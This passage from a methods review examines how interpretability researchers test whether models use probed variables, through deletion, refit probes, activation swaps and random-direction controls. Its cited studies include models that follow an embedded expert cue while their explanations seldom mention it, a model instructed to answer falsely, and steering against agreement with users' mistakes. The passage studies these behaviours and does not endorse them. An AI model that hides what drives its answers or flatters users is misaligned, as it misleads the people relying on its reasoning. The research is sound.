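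The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. With ten random directions, a permutation test can't give a $p$-value below 1/11, and the random directions weren't matched in variance. The abstract describes this deletion as LEACE, but a footnote says the full LEACE method has not been tested. A variant that partly adjusted for covariance lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points ($p = 0.12$).

### The refit check

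Many studies delete a single direction and never check whether the variable is gone. *Refit the Probe* tested this practice on small four-layer networks: transformers, two older kinds of recurrent network, and two versions of Mamba, a newer recurrent design. The networks learned to track whether a count is odd or even, combine a series of permutations, and track how many brackets are open. After deleting a probe's direction, the researcher ran a refit check, training one new probe on the edited activations to see whether the variable could still be read.

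The new probes recovered the original accuracy. In one transformer, probe accuracy on bracket depth was 100% before and after the deletion. In a Mamba network tracking odd and even counts, it went from 98.7% to 98.8%. Across 15 combinations of task and network, with four training runs each, 58 of the 60 new probes scored within 0.02 of the originals. Deleting every direction used by a probe with several output classes didn't prevent this recovery either.

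The paper explains why with the example $h = (y, y)$, in which a network stores the same variable twice. Suppose the probe reads only the first copy. Deleting its direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. If the later layers also read the first copy, the model fails at its task, and the researcher seems to have removed a variable the model needs. If they read the second copy, the model's performance doesn't change, and the variable seems unused. The variable is still there in both cases, so neither a large drop in performance nor a drop near zero can show whether the model needs it.

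Both patterns appeared in the experiments. Deleting one direction reduced the transformer's accuracy on bracket depth by close to a third, even though the new probe could still read depth perfectly. On the other two tasks, the reported losses were 0% to 4.9%, but an appendix lists losses of 19% and 32% for two of the networks that tracked odd and even counts.

The researcher then used INLP to delete many more directions and compared the damage with that from random subspaces of the same size. Losses here are relative, so 1 means that the model falls to chance. On the counting and permutation tasks, nine of the ten combinations lost 0.78 to 0.98, while the random subspaces cost at most 0.04. Two pretrained models, fine-tuned to track odd and even counts, gave similar results:

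| Model | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Loss from INLP | Loss from random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 98.1% | 53.8% | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M | 98.0% | 63.5% | 0.89 | 0.013 |

The erasure in the pretrained models was partial. Only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs, including those on brackets, reached chance accuracy (50%) before hitting the limit of 256 deleted directions. The paper therefore treats the losses as lower bounds on the effect of full erasure. The losses also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia.

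These results show that the small single-direction losses were misleading, but they are weaker evidence about how the networks work. Almost all the counting and permutation results came from the last layer of the small networks, and the results for the pretrained models came from the last two or three layers. After the last layer, only a normalisation step and the output layer remain. The output layer is much like a linear probe for the answer, so erasing everything a linear probe can read at that point is almost certain to ruin the output.

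The bracket task is more informative because the transformer had three layers left to run after the deletion. Deleting 32 directions after the first layer worsened performance by 0.83, compared with 0.04 for a random subspace. The erasure was incomplete there too, since even after 100 deletions a new probe identified depth 31% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing.

One run of the small Mamba network had the opposite result. After 23 deletions, a new probe scored 51.4% on odd and even counts, close to guessing, yet the network did the task as well as before. The deletion was at the last layer, so the output layer must have got the answer from activations in which the new probe couldn't read it. This run is therefore weaker evidence than such a result would ordinarily be that the network doesn't need the variable in linear form. Perhaps the normalisation step made the answer readable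 again, or the new probe was a poor one. A variable that passes the refit check may still be available to the model.

Nonlinear encodings cause a similar problem. Suppose an activation contains $y$ and also $a$ and $b$, the two features from the example of usable information whose product is $y$. After the researcher deletes $y$, no linear probe can recover it, but a later layer could still compute it by multiplying $a$ and $b$. Researchers can also refit a nonlinear probe, which would catch this case but doesn't settle in general whether $y$ can be recovered. Ravfogel and colleagues found in 2022 that blocking one kind of nonlinear probe didn't reliably block others.

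The choice of layer also affects the results of deleting a single direction. In Pythia-160M, the probe for bracket depth was most accurate at the last layer, but deleting its direction hurt performance most four layers earlier. In Mamba-130M, deleting the direction at the last layer reduced performance by 0.7 points, while deleting it four layers earlier reduced performance by 46. A researcher who deleted the direction only at the layer where the probe was most accurate would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

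### Swapping in a value from another run

Deletion tests whether a model needs a variable. To test whether a representation is enough to produce an answer, researchers copy activations from a second run, the donor, into the run they are studying. In *Refit the Probe*, copying one activation at the second-to-last of Mamba-130M's 24 layers recovered 97.5% of the difference between the two runs on odd and even counts. This shows that the activation contains nearly everything the answer depends on. The test doesn't isolate the count, because copying the activation also transfers everything else it contains.

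Copying only the component along a probe's direction seems more precise, but Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can change the output through a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Suppose that a network stores $x$ as

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

In normal use, the output comes entirely from $h_3$, because $h_1$ has no effect on it and $h_2$ is always zero. A probe could also read $x$ perfectly from the direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. If the original run has $x = 1$ and the donor has $x = 5$, replacing the original's component along $v$ with the donor's changes $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$, which is the donor's answer. The experiment appears to succeed perfectly, even though the network doesn't normally use $v$ to produce its answer and $h_3$ still contains 1.

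*Pretty Linear Liars* copies only values that the donor really had along the direction, to limit this risk. The example shows that this isn't enough, because the value 5 was also real, but the combination $(3,2,1)$ never occurs naturally. Methods that search for the direction with the largest effect on the output are especially likely to find such pathways.

Deletion can mislead in the same way. Projecting $v$ out of $(x,0,x)$ leaves $(x/2,\,-x/2,\,x)$, and the output falls to zero, as if the network had lost the variable. The refit check catches this, because a new probe can still read $x$ from any of the three coordinates. For swaps, the researcher can split the direction into parts and test whether each part varies in normal use and affects the output.

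A swap can also change the output just because the copied activation came from somewhere else. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. This cue made the three main models choose that answer more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points, but their explanations seldom mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the models used the cue internally when they wrote those explanations.

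Copying internal states from the run that produced the answer into the run that explained it shifted the measured prediction by 0.194. Copying states from a run whose cue named a different option shifted it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect didn't depend on which option the cue named. The first shift alone therefore doesn't show that the explanation uses the cue. A swap needs two donor runs, one that shares the variable's value with the original run and one that doesn't. Darade and Thorat's swaps in the base-digit networks were convincing because they changed one input at a time and only changing the digit position altered the answer.

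### Which parts of a probe's direction matter

A direction can affect the output even if most of what the probe reads along it doesn't. Tiwari and colleagues studied this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give false answers to questions about factual statements and used a truth probe at layer 20, where the autoencoder has 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, then by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

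They then deleted different sets of features and counted how often the model switched between "true" and "false":

| What they deleted | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features ranked high by both measures | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Despite its title, *Decodability is Not Causality* shows that the probe's direction clearly affects the model's answers. It also shows that a feature's alignment with the probe is a poor guide to its effect on the output. Alignment ignores how active a feature is. When the researchers chose 16 features by both alignment and activity, deleting them changed 17.6% of answers.

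The comparison somewhat favors the features ranked high by both measures, because one of those measures already reflects the output. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between these features and the ones that mattered only to the probe shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. Random features are also a weak control, because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given prompt, and deleting inactive features does nothing.

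Counting changed answers can also mislead. In one test on 800 statements, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "true" to "false". The deletion may have pushed all the answers towards "false" without making the model any less able to tell which statements are true. Replacing each feature with its average value would remove the information it carries without shifting its average. The study also covers only one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

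### What random directions can and can't rule out

Researchers usually compare an intervention with random directions. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined what this comparison can show. They used pairs of contrasting examples to build a direction that would make Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with a user's mistakes, added it to the activations at layer 28, and measured its effect on 128 test items. They then tried three kinds of random direction, 320 of each, all scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

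| How they drew the random directions | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction | Directions that beat the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0 of 320 |
| Within the top eight principal components | 0.338 | 0 of 320 |
| From the same pairs, with random signs | 0.577 | 4 of 320 |

Isotropic directions averaged 26.5% of the real direction's effect, though they were almost perpendicular to it. Directions that pointed mostly elsewhere, with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real one, had 73% of its effect. Comparing the real direction with isotropic ones therefore only tests whether it has more effect than a nearly perpendicular direction, and many other directions would pass that test.

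To build a direction with random signs, the researchers randomly chose which example in each pair to subtract from the other, then averaged the differences. This keeps the data and the method but is supposed to remove the concept. The real direction failed to beat these controls at the required 1% level ($p = 0.016$). However, the four controls that beat it had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were close to copies of it.

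It is easy to see how this happens. If all the pairs differed in exactly the same way, the average with random signs would always point along the real direction or directly opposite to it. In general, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(d_i\cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\lVert d_i\rVert)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference within pair $i$, $u$ is the real direction scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more pairs doesn't solve the problem. Luo and colleagues point out that the overlap doesn't make the $p$-value invalid. It does mean that the test compares the real direction partly with near-copies of itself, so they recommend reporting the cosines along with the result. They measured effects at different cosines for only one behaviour, at one layer of one model.

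Eftekharizadeh found a case where a control with scrambled labels exposed a weakness that a control with random directions did not. In Llama-3.2-3B, a linear model could predict how the activation changed with the option that the cue named, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Deleting the corresponding direction changed Llama's prediction at the start of its explanation by 0.28% as much as changing the cue did. This effect was still larger than that of deleting covariance-matched random directions in all three repetitions, but deleting directions fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it.

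Eftekharizadeh concludes that this experiment doesn't show that the explanation uses the cue, but doesn't claim that the model ignores it. That seems right, though the scrambled directions may have the same problem as those with random signs, since they come from the same differences between activations with different cue letters. With at most seven letters, those differences probably lie mostly in about six dimensions, where two unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.4. The cue itself could therefore account for some of the 61% to 76%.

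The size of the edit also needs checking. Deleting a direction removes whatever component the activation has along it, so two directions of equal length can produce edits of very different sizes. In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, swapping the cue's component passed all the preset tests. But these swaps changed the activations about three times as much as swaps along the scrambled directions and about twelve times as much as swaps along the covariance-matched ones, which might explain their larger effect.

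### Used, not used or neither

An intervention supports a conclusion about use only when several checks agree:

| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| A new probe can still read the variable after the deletion | Neither, whatever happens to the output |
| New probes fail, but matched control deletions do as much damage | Neither |
| New probes fail, and the output changes much more than under the controls | The model uses the variable or something deleted along with it |
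| The same, and swapping in a different value gives the donor's answer, while swapping in the same value changes nothing | Used |
| New probes fail, the output stays within a margin set in advance, and the same procedure detects a variable known to matter | Not used at this location on these prompts |

The control deletions should match the real one in the number of directions removed, the variance those directions hold and the size of the edit. To show with a swap that the model uses the information, the researcher also has to check for dormant pathways and choose donors that differ as little as possible apart from the probed property. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the kinds of prompts tested.

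It is harder to show that a model doesn't use a variable than to show that it does. The new probes should include nonlinear ones, and the researcher should also train them at later layers. If the deletion covers only one token, later attention layers can copy the variable back from other tokens, and the model will then perform its task as well as before. The study also needs enough data to detect an effect as large as the margin.
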